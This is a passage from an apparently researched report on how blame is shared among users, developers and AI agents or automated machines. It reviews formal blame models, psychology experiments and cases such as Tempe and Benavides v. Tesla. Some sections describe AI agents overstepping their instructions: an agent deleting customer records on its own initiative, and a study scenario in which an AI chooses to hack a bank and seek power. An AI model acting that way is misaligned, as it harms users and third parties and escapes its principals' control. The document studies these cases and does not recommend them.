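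Blame also depends on beliefs. Chockler and Halpern define it as expected responsibility, which is the actor's average responsibility across every situation the actor thought possible before acting, weighted by probability. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle holds live bullets but not which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each marksman's blame is 1/10. The calculation can also use the beliefs that someone ought to have had. A doctor who prescribes a drug with no idea that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure gets no blame if the calculation uses the doctor's own beliefs, but a lot if it uses the beliefs of someone who had read the literature.

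The formula matches ordinary judgement reasonably well in at least one setting. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review, describes a study by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. The formula predicted how people assigned responsibility to the players better than two rival models, including one based on how far off each player's count was.

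The same arithmetic can show what misjudging an agent's autonomy does to blame. Chockler and Halpern use the actor's own beliefs, so putting in an observer's beliefs adapts their measure. Imagine that a user tells an agent to clear out old files, and a company's customer records disappear. The observer considers three explanations:

- The instruction covered the records and alone caused the loss. The user's responsibility is 1.
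- The instruction covered the records, but the agent was going to delete them anyway to free up space, so either was sufficient. The agent's plan would have to change before the loss depended on the instruction, so *k* is 1 and the user's responsibility is 1/2.
- The instruction did not cover the records, and the agent would have deleted them whatever the user did. The user's responsibility is 0.

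Suppose the evidence supports probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but a second observer has an inflated idea of the agent's autonomy.

| Explanation | User's responsibility | Probability on the evidence | Probability with inflated autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone caused the loss | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Instruction and agent each sufficient | 1/2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| User's conduct made no difference | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
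| **Blame for the user** | | **0.75** | **0.35** |

The first figure is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.75, and the second is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. In this invented example, the user's blame falls by more than half although the user did the same thing. Underestimating autonomy raises the user's blame. An observer who takes the agent for a mere tool, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, arrives at 0.95.

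A user can still be responsible for a harm when the agent acted on its own initiative. If the harm required both the user's instruction and the agent's unprompted step, as it did in the PocketOS case, the user and the agent each have a responsibility of 1. The same is true of two people when it takes both their rocks to break a bottle. An observer who concludes that the user made no difference has mistaken an agent that chose the means for one that acted independently of the user.

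The formula also departs from Hart and Honoré here. If the second person would not have started a fire without seeing the smoker's flames, Chockler and Halpern count the smoker as a cause too. They put the smoker's responsibility at 1/2, although their definition seems to give 1, because the forest would not have burned without the cigarette.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) sees an advantage in making people who disagree about causes argue about which model of events is better. After an AI incident, they would have to argue about what the agent would have done without the instruction it was given.

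Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the actor, both of which matter to moral judgement. For AI agents, the most serious omission is the duty to prevent harm. The formula can count a failure to press a stop button as an act and score it. But if any one of several people could have stopped the agent, each of them scores 1, whether engineer on duty or visitor standing by the console. The path model distinguishes the engineer from the visitor by whether each had an obligation to step in.

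## Experiments on whether autonomous-seeming agents draw blame away from people

If people treat an AI agent's act as a free choice late in the chain of events leading to a harm, they should blame the agent more, and the person behind it less, as the agent becomes more independent. Researchers have tested this by describing or staging a harm in which a machine seems more or less autonomous. Most find that people blame a machine more when it seems to act on its own. Researchers disagree on whether people then blame the humans less, partly because they asked the question in different ways.

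### Who chose the bank hack

Carro and Lagnado ran the most direct test with an AI, using their story about a bank hack. About 160 people in the UK and US each read one of the three versions and rated the blame of the AI and its user, Henry Brown, separately. When Brown ordered the hack, average blame out of 100 was 87 for him and 47 for the AI. When he asked it only to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose hacking, the averages were 50 for him and 74 for the AI. When the AI also chose the goal, they were 49 and 73.

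Letting the AI choose the means therefore reversed the ranking, but letting it choose the goal as well did not increase its blame further. An AI that pursued money to gain influence got no more blame than one that took a vague request much too far. Ratings of who caused the loss followed the same pattern.

Perhaps people care about who chose the wrongful act, not who set the goal behind it. Or the last version may not have made the AI seem much more independent. In that version, Brown tells the AI about his political projects and his wish to fund a campaign, and the conversation prompts the AI to pursue power. Readers put the chance of the same loss without Brown at 41 out of 100 when he had asked for money and 48 when he had only talked about his plans, a difference that could be due to chance. Carro and Lagnado did not ask how autonomous the AI seemed, so we can't tell from their data which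 explanation is right. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the samples were also too small to rule out a modest effect, such as a true difference of 10 points in either direction.

Blame for the user, Brown, fell from 87 to 50, but his behaviour changed too, so the drop is not clear evidence that the AI's autonomy protected him. In one version he is "a malicious user" who orders a crime, and in the next he makes a careless request. Almost anyone would blame him less for the careless request, whatever they thought of the AI. A cleaner test would keep his words the same and vary only how the AI came to hack the bank.

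Readers' explanations suggest that autonomy was one of several considerations. In a preliminary study, 50 people read only a version in which the AI chose the means. About 26% of their explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% autonomy, and 18% a broken norm.

### The same act by a person and by an AI

Carro and Lagnado then tested another 160 people with the roles in the story swapped, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Together, the two studies show how much blame a person and an AI each get for the same role.

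| Part in the story | Blame if a person plays it | Blame if the AI plays it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out the order | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack when asked for money | 94 | 74 |

The person gets more blame in every row. The biggest gap is for obeying an order, where the person gets 40 points more than the AI. Carro and Lagnado argue that because a person is free to refuse, readers assume that one who complies shares the aim, while an AI seems compelled by its instructions. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) similarly proposes that people hold the human teammate more responsible because the AI seems less autonomous.

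None of these stories has a person instructing another person, so they can't show whether an AI protects its user from blame more or less than a hired human hacker would. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado made a comparison of this kind in a different setting in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*. Their 298 participants read about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after using a mental health service. The patient had talked either to an AI therapist or to a human helpline worker, who was caring, followed a script or was uncaring. Participants separately rated the AI therapist or helpline worker, the founder who had designed the AI or trained the worker, and the clinician who had recommended the service, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

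People blamed the AI and human therapists about equally. But when the human was uncaring, they blamed him much more than the founder or the clinician, whereas they never blamed the AI significantly more than the people behind it. Average blame across all three parties was higher in the AI version, presumably mostly because people blamed the founder and the clinician more, since the therapists' ratings hardly differed. A human intermediary seems to have protected the founder better than an AI did here. That may be reasonable, since people who design a chatbot have more control over what it says than people who train a helpline worker have over what the worker says.

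### Adding a developer and splitting the AI

In the first bank-hack studies, readers could blame only the user or the AI. Carro and Lagnado next added the AI's developer. In one version, the user ordered the hack, and the developer had released the AI despite finding in tests that it could identify banks' systems and suggest ways to attack them. Average blame was 88 for the user, 78 for the developer and 49 for the AI. In the other version, the user asked only for money, the AI robbed the bank to get it, and the developer had not tested the AI properly. Average blame was 82 for the developer, 68 for the AI and 36 for the user.

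Carro and Lagnado compare the user's blame score of 36 with his score of 50 in the version with no developer. They conclude that adding a human to the story lowers blame for the other human but not for the AI. The result is surprising because the new story gave readers an extra reason to blame Brown, who had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised.

However, the story with no developer also included a paragraph about Brown's political campaign, which the developer story left out. The preliminary study is a closer comparison because its story also had no campaign, and the user's average blame in that study was 45. The drop from 45 to 36 is small enough to be chance, so the evidence that a blameworthy developer reduces blame on the user is weak.

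Describing the AI as two components had a stronger effect. Another 160 people read that it consisted of a language model, which planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. When Brown, the user, had ordered the hack, blame ratings were 93 for him, 48 for the model and 50 for the tool. When the AI had chosen to hack, they were 28 for Brown, 70 for the model and 79 for the tool. Brown's 28 is well below both 50 and 45, a difference too large to put down to chance. He had done nothing different and the AI had no more freedom than before, so the two-component description was apparently enough to reduce his blame.

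Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over however many parts they can see. If this also happens outside experiments, an incident report that lists the model, the coding tool and the cloud host separately, as accounts of PocketOS did, could lower blame for the user even if readers judge the agent's autonomy correctly.

### Robots, labels and warning systems

Researchers asked similar questions about robots long before AI agents existed. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) varied a robot's autonomy and its transparency, meaning how well people understood why it had done something unexpected. According to a summary in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023), people gave an autonomous robot more blame and more credit than a non-autonomous one, even when its autonomous behaviour did not directly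 contribute to the task. Transparency made more difference when the robot was more autonomous, and people who understood its behaviour blamed others less.

Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan later gave 164 people accounts of errors involving a human and a robot. According to NC State, the university that announced the results, people usually blamed the robot when it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it. In the comparison case the human was operating the robot, so the human's job changed along with the machine's autonomy, as it did with the bank hack. People may be right to blame someone less for monitoring a robot than for operating it, because the person monitoring it has usually done less to cause the error.

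In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) avoided this problem by changing only what they called the machine. In one of their accident reports, a metal rod impales a worker's shoulder while he is repairing a conveyor belt at a car plant. Depending on the version, "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" was moving the rod along the production line. Each of 145 people read eight reports, four with a robot and four with a machine, and rated the blame on a seven-point scale.

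People blamed the "autonomous robot" 0.29 points more than the "machine". They also thought it more capable of planning and self-control, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in blame. But blame for the manager in charge of safety hardly changed. It was 0.03 points higher with the robot, and the margin of error rules out a drop of more than about a tenth of a point. This is the best evidence against the idea that people are automatically blamed less when a machine seems autonomous. The increase in blame for the machine itself was also small, though a second experiment with 143 people found a similar increase of 0.35 points.

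Replacing "machine" with "autonomous robot" changed two things at once, because it added "autonomous" and also swapped "machine" for "robot". Dawtry and Callan's third experiment described the robot's capabilities instead. In it, 282 people read about an armed military robot that fired during a raid in unclear circumstances, after which a wounded girl died. The average blame rating was 3.53 for a more sophisticated robot, with better sensors and less human oversight, and 2.95 for a simpler one. Blame for the commanding officer was 5.0 in both cases. Blame for the robot's operator was 4.90 with the simpler robot and 4.73 with the more sophisticated one. That difference could be chance, although a sample of this size could miss a drop of up to half a point.

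People can hold a machine partly responsible even when it doesn't seem autonomous. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave 746 people stories about a driver with an AI warning system, which either spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate. Participants strongly agreed that the system was just a tool, but they also held it partly responsible for a crash if it had been active. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the system's responsibility 47 points higher when it was active than when it was inactive, and the driver's 28 points lower. They still rated the driver 68 points above the system. Whether the system had a voice made no difference, which counts against the idea that people hold an AI responsible only because it seems human.

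In a follow-up, 194 people read similar crash stories about a warning system with no AI. They did not rate the system as more responsible when it was active, so calling a device AI does seem to affect how people judge the device. Its effect on how they judge the driver is much less clear. Participants rated the driver 17 points less responsible when the ordinary system was active. Longin and colleagues treat this as no effect because it was not distinguishable from chance in their main statistical model. But the margins of error around this drop and the earlier 28-point drop overlap widely, so a working warning system may make the driver seem less responsible whether or not it uses AI.

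These stories all make it fairly clear what the machine did, but when the cause is uncertain, a machine that seems more capable may get less of the blame. Kawai and colleagues had 48 young adults in Japan play a game for real money against a person, a robot and a computer. In each of ten rounds, both players chose between taking more and giving way, and their pay depended on both choices. Everyone did worse than the average they had been led to expect, and it was unclear whose choices were responsible. People who thought the robot better able to plan and act were less inclined to see it as the cause. One explanation is that they doubted an intelligent robot would have played badly, and blamed themselves instead. The finding is only a correlation in a small group.

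### When people must divide 100%

Joo had some participants divide a fixed 100% of the blame and others give independent ratings. The two methods produced different results. How much of a mind people saw in an AI varied, but its autonomy did not.

In the survey based on real incidents, participants assigned the AI an average of only 8% of the responsibility, compared with 40% for its programmer, 35% for the company and 17% for the government. For each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, the AI's share was 3.8 percentage points higher and the company's was 3.0 points lower, so some blame seems to shift from the company to its software.

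The next experiment used the story of Tay, the vaccine-ranking program described as having a dog and liking Star Wars, and another about a program that censored news. This time 163 people rated each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7. Giving the AI a personality raised its average rating from 2.36 to 3.03. The company's rating also rose, from 5.63 to 6.04, as did the programmer's, from 5.78 to 6.13. The increases for the company and programmer could be due to chance, but neither suggests that people blamed them less.

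Joo then went back to measuring blame in percentages, with another 101 people who read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. One version called the AI Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar and can make intentional decisions. The AI received 10.2% of the blame in that version and 5.8% in the other, while the company received 23.2% and 29.5%. Both differences were statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. Neither would be significant at the standard 5% level on the more usual two-tailed test. The company's share also fell by more than the AI's rose, and the programmer's share was 2.8 points higher, which would be odd if Tony had simply taken the company's blame.

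When blame is measured as shares of a fixed total, it can seem to shift from one party to another when it has not. Suppose an observer rates a company's blame at 60 out of 100 and its AI's at 20. The company's share is 60/80, or 75%. If the AI's rating rises to 40 and the company's stays at 60, the company's share falls to 60/100, or 60%. Someone who saw only the percentages would conclude that 15 percentage points of blame had shifted from the company to the AI.

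Joo's independent ratings can be converted into shares in the same way. The scale starts at 1, so subtracting 1 from each average makes zero mean no fault.

| Party | Rating with no personality | Rating with personality | Share with no personality | Share with personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.36 | 2.03 | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Programmer | 4.78 | 5.13 | 32.3% | 31.2% |
| Company | 4.63 | 5.04 | 31.3% | 30.7% |
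| Government | 4.02 | 4.23 | 27.2% | 25.7% |

When an AI has a personality, all four blame ratings go up, but only the AI's share of the total blame increases. The same answers could support a headline that people blame companies more, or one that the AI takes blame away from companies.

"Shifting" blame can therefore mean that a party's share gets smaller or that people blame it less. Only the second means that the party escapes some accountability. Joo advises caution about the scapegoating result for this reason, and notes that Dong and Bocian found a similar inconsistency between the two kinds of question. The question format may not explain all of the difference, because Joo's studies also used different stories and participants.

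Independent ratings have weaknesses too. People can blame everyone heavily without having to choose between them, and a programmer's blame rating that is already close to 6 out of 7 can't rise much. Joo suggests that this format may also make it harder for people to distinguish the parties' roles. Even so, researchers need independent ratings to find out whether an agent's apparent autonomy makes people less critical of a company.

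People can receive less blame even when raters don't have to divide a fixed total among the parties. In the bank-hack study that split the AI in two, the user's blame dropped to 28 even though the average ratings for all parties added up to 177, compared with 123 when the AI was a single system. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants in total, one of which found something similar. The stories, about driving, medicine and the military, involved a human and a machine that each acted autonomously and either broke a norm or respected it. More blame for either one went with less blame for the other, and people blamed a norm-breaker about as much whether it was human or machine. The reduction seems to come from having another culprit available, whether a person or an AI.

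In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that people who had handed their duties to autonomous cars or robot soldiers were blamed less than drivers and soldiers who had done the same duties themselves. As the humans became less involved, or knew less about the programming that led to the harm, participants redirected blame to others. Joo based the percentage question partly on this study, so "redirected" may have the same ambiguity here. The humans who handed over their duties had also done less, which is a good reason to blame them less.

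The experiments give little evidence that an agent's apparent autonomy is enough to reduce blame on people. When researchers kept the humans' behaviour the same and used independent ratings, as Dawtry and Callan did with their labels and Joo did with Tay, blame on the machine rose without a measurable fall in blame on the humans. Participants blamed humans less mainly when the humans had done less or when the story included more parties to blame.

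### What people believe and what the machine did

In most of these experiments, participants read a story that describes how autonomous the machine was. Such experiments measure how blame responds to autonomy once people accept that description, but they can't show whether people judge autonomy correctly. Carro and Lagnado's participants, for example, read that the AI "ultimately decided, autonomously" to hack the bank. People judging a real incident have to work out for themselves how autonomous the machine was.

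Dawtry and Callan came closer to testing for a mistake, because the accident was the same whichever label they used, so any difference in blame would come from the label alone. But readers had few other details, and could reasonably assume that an "autonomous robot" had more control over its movements than a "machine".

The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment with Robovie, a humanoid robot that appeared to act by itself while a person controlled it remotely. Participants played a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize, and Robovie miscounted their score and told them they had lost. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews afterwards, 65% said Robovie was at least partly to blame. If participants believed the robot was acting by itself, many of them blamed it for something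 its operator did. The experiment doesn't show how much this false impression added to the blame, because it had no comparison group that knew about the operator.

Kawai and colleagues' money game had a similar gap. The researchers told participants that the robot used AI to read their facial expressions and make decisions, but it played six "take more" and four "give way" moves in random order. They measured how much of a mind participants thought the robot had, but not whether participants believed the cover story. Almost none of this research has directly tested whether misjudging a machine's autonomy affects blame. Such a test would record how independent people thought the machine was, compare that with a log of what it did, and measure how well the error predicted their blame.

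Another limit is that most participants were paid volunteers on survey sites, often from the UK or US. Qiao and colleagues, for example, paid £0.90 for a six-minute task. People who read a few paragraphs about an invented bank have lost nothing, know none of the parties and don't have to defend their judgement to anyone. Their answers are useful for comparing versions of a story, but the absolute amounts of blame they assign are a poor guide to how much PocketOS's customers, for example, would assign.

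| Study | Task | What varied | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and Lagnado, levels of autonomy | Read about an AI bank hack | Who chose the means and the goal | Independent ratings | AI's blame rose and user's fell when the AI chose the means; no further change when it chose the goal |
| Carro and Lagnado, swapped roles | Same story | Whether a person or the AI did the hacking | Independent ratings | The person got more blame for the same act |
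| Carro and Lagnado, developer | Same story | Who chose the means, with a negligent developer added | Independent ratings | Developer got 78 to 82; weak evidence that the user's blame fell |
| Carro and Lagnado, split system | Same story | Who chose the means, with the AI described as two parts | Independent ratings | User's blame fell to 28 when the AI chose the means |
| Qiao and colleagues | Read about a patient's self-harm | AI or human therapist; level of empathy | Independent ratings | Therapists got similar blame; people behind the AI apparently got more |
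| Kim and Hinds | Judged a robot's part in a task | Autonomy and transparency | Blame and credit | Autonomous robot got more of both |
| Furlough and colleagues | Judged errors by a human and a robot | Human operated or only monitored the robot | Blame | People usually blamed the autonomous robot |
| Dawtry and Callan | Read about accidents | "Autonomous robot" or "machine"; sophistication | Independent ratings | Robot's blame rose; humans' did not measurably change |
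| Longin and colleagues | Read about a car crash | Warning system active or inactive, with or without AI | Independent ratings | Active AI shared responsibility; an ordinary tool did not |
| Kawai and colleagues | Played a game for money | Human, robot or computer partner | Ratings of self and partner | A robot that seemed more capable seemed less of a cause |
| Joo, percentages | Read about harm by an AI | Perceived mind, measured or manipulated | Fixed-sum | AI's share rose and company's fell |
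| Joo, separate scales | Read about harm by an AI | Whether the AI had a personality | Independent ratings | AI's blame rose; company's did not fall |
| Meier and colleagues | Read about harm by a human and a machine | Which of them broke a norm | Blame and causation | Norm-breakers got more blame; in one study, blame for one party lowered the other's |
| McManus and colleagues | Judged harm by vehicles and soldiers | Human control or autonomous technology | Blame across several parties | Less involved humans got less blame |
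| University of Washington | Met a robot that miscounted a score | Nothing; the robot was secretly under remote control | Interview | 65% blamed the robot at least partly |

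## Why the person beside the machine is sometimes blamed too much

An AI's apparent independence doesn't always protect the people around it from blame. The person closest to a machine sometimes takes the blame for events that its software and designers largely controlled. Much of the evidence comes from partly automated cars, where software does most of the driving but the person at the wheel is still officially the driver.

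### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

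One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off backup pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made it worse, but the control room did not show the water level directly, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

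Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them kept raising the nose when he needed to lower it, and the plane stalled. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had time to recover, but the stall warning probably didn't help. It stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and started again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. French investigators listed the plane's feedback to the crew among the causes, along with the crew's training and responses, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

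In both cases, people kept formal authority while the system had taken over most of the practical control. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software handles. Regulators also count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the failure is officially the pilot's alone.

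Malle's path model suggests why observers might accept this. An operator's obligation to prevent the harm is easy to find in a regulation, manual or job description, but observers have to understand how the system worked to know whether the operator could have prevented it. Jer Crane was in a somewhat similar position at PocketOS, because he had authority over the agent but no time to use it. Unlike the Air France pilots, he had decided how to set up the system.

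Some failures of automated systems don't create a moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made the machine display that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could also learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain.

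Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, and the evidence about blame is mostly press coverage. The accidents show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is. We also can't tell from them how much of the blame was an effect of automation and how much came from the ordinary habit of blaming whoever was on duty.

### When the driver and the car both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues looked for the pattern in five experiments, reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. In most versions, the car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to watch and correct mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. In the first experiments, participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

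When only one driver made a mistake, people gave that driver ratings about 60 points higher than the other driver's, and it made little difference whether that driver was the human or the machine. But when the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, people gave the human higher ratings than the machine, whichever of them was the main driver.

| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
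|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description of a crash | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description of a crash | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

The effect almost disappeared in the largest and most representative sample, falling from 10.7 points to 2.6. Experiments 4 and 5 used the same kind of article, so the drop is probably due to who took part. In the national sample, 33 of 40 demographic groups still blamed the human more, but a gap of 2.6 points is a weak basis for predicting how the American public will react to crashes.

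When both drivers of a car were machines and both made mistakes, the machine's average blame rating was 68. It dropped to 57 if a human was watching the machine, and to 53 if the machine was watching a human, although the mistakes were the same. Awad and colleagues conclude that drivers are blamed more than machines mainly because people go easier on the machine when there is a human in the car. If so, the driver may be getting a fair amount of blame while the manufacturer gets too little. The researchers worried that juries would let carmakers off in such cases and leave them with little reason to improve their designs.

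*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found instead, in two studies, that people blamed machines more than humans who had made the same mistakes. In the first study, 198 people each read six crash stories, and in the second, another 317 each read five. Every story had a single driver, and each participant judged either only human drivers or only machines. The difference in blame was small and, in the second study, inconclusive for simple situations.

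People blamed drivers less for mistakes in harder situations. In the second study, average blame for both kinds of driver was about 73 out of 100 for a mistake in a simple situation, 61 in an unfamiliar one and 47 in a complex one. Machines got more blame, but higher expectations don't seem to explain this, because participants had thought the machines slightly more likely to make a mistake.

The most obvious difference between the two sets of experiments is whether anyone else was available to blame. Franklin's machines drove alone. Awad's second experiment also included a fully automated car, which received an average rating of 76, compared with 60 for a machine that had a human watching it. So the results are compatible, since people can be harsh on a machine that drives alone and more lenient on one that shares the car with a person. The method of comparison may also matter, since Awad's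 participants rated the human and the machine side by side, while Franklin's saw only one of them.

Neither team asked what the human could realistically have done. Dutch researchers examined this question in 2022 with 250 licensed drivers recruited online. In the researchers' stories, a partly automated car had been driving itself without trouble for a long time when it suddenly prompted the driver to take over. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying attention or had been distracted for seconds or minutes, either by choosing to use the car's entertainment system or by their mind wandering.

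Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points out of 100 less aware of the situation than attentive ones, and recognized that less aware drivers were less able to take control. But these ratings had no measurable effect on how responsible they held the driver. They held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, and in every version they held the car and its manufacturer far less responsible than the driver.

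One defence of these participants is that distracted drivers gave up control themselves, which Alicke counts as a reason for blame. That would justify blaming a driver who chose to play with the entertainment system, but it is less convincing for one whose mind wandered during a long, monotonous drive, as most people's would. Yet participants blamed the two about equally, though with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference.

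Participants also weren't told whether the crash in the story was avoidable or how badly people supervise machines. Most of them (201 of 250) had rarely or never driven a partly automated car. Participants may simply have overestimated what a driver can do in a few seconds. The researchers think a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the outcome, but someone who thinks drivers accept the risk when they switch the system on could reasonably disagree.

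### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the software and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down at her lap until just before the impact. Within days, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

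Two months later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary report. According to Elish, it described two software failures. The car had not recognised the pedestrian as a person, and the Volvo's own safety features, including automatic braking, were off whenever Uber's software was driving. If those features had been on, the car would probably have stopped in time.

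In its final report, in November 2019, the NTSB still gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The agency listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

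The safety driver had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she had a working brake and her job was to watch the road. The argument for calling her a moral crumple zone is that the people who built a test car without its automatic braking also had control, and had time to consider their decisions, but only she faced charges. This may have as much to do with criminal law as with how people perceive machines, since it is easier to prosecute one person for looking at a phone than a company for a series of engineering decisions.

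The police chief's early statement is better evidence of misjudgement. Investigators had not yet reported what the software did, so nobody could say with much confidence that Uber was not at fault.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to answer a similar question in exact percentages. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. Despite its name, Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

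In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), it awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation. These awards total $42.6 million, Tesla's third of about $129 million in total compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla alone would pay. McGee had already settled separately with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, as Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported.

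The jury assigned McGee twice Tesla's share of the fault, which fits the finding that people blame the human more when both fail. But it also ordered Tesla to pay punitive damages nearly five times what the company owed in compensation. Awad and colleagues had expected juries to be lenient with carmakers in this kind of case, and this one was not. However, this was a single jury that sat through a trial, whereas Awad's participants read a short account.

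The jury may also have seen the driver's mistake as partly Tesla's doing. The plaintiffs argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers about what the system could do. If that is right, dividing 100% of the fault between the driver and Tesla hides how their faults overlap, because a company that encourages people to overestimate its system helps cause their inattention.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group supporting Tesla's appeal, treats the driver's 67% share of the fault as a reason not to punish the company. It argues that Florida law rules out punitive damages when someone else was mainly at fault, or when the manufacturer met industry standards or took steps to reduce the danger. It notes that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers to stay attentive, and that McGee admitted looking down and speeding. The plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability,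 which makes a company liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The jury therefore made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability, so Tesla's 33% share is a poor measure of how much moral blame the jurors placed on it.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation wants any punitive damages limited to the same amount as the compensation, about $43 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also backs Tesla, lists the appeal as pending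 on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

Sometimes the driver was in control. After a Tesla hit a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Anyone who blamed the software because Autopilot was on would have overestimated the car's autonomy. Tesla has said that McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, so evidence about the pedal matters in his case too.

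### Sharing a job with an AI

People may also hold a human more responsible when the machine is a colleague and not a vehicle. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports four studies with 1,801 participants, who imagined a team of two processing loan applications at a bank. The second team member was either an AI or another employee, and in some versions participants imagined being the first member themselves. In the story, an audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Participants weren't told which member was at fault, and they divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100.

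| Study | Whose responsibility | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2, serious mistake | Another employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2, minor mistake | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | Participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | Participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

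In every comparison, people assigned the human a larger share of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI. (The paper's summary gives the largest difference as 14.2 points, but the averages in its text give 13.2.) They did this even when it meant taking more responsibility themselves. In the first study, though, they still assigned slightly more than half to the AI, so they took more responsibility only in the sense that they shifted less of it to the AI.

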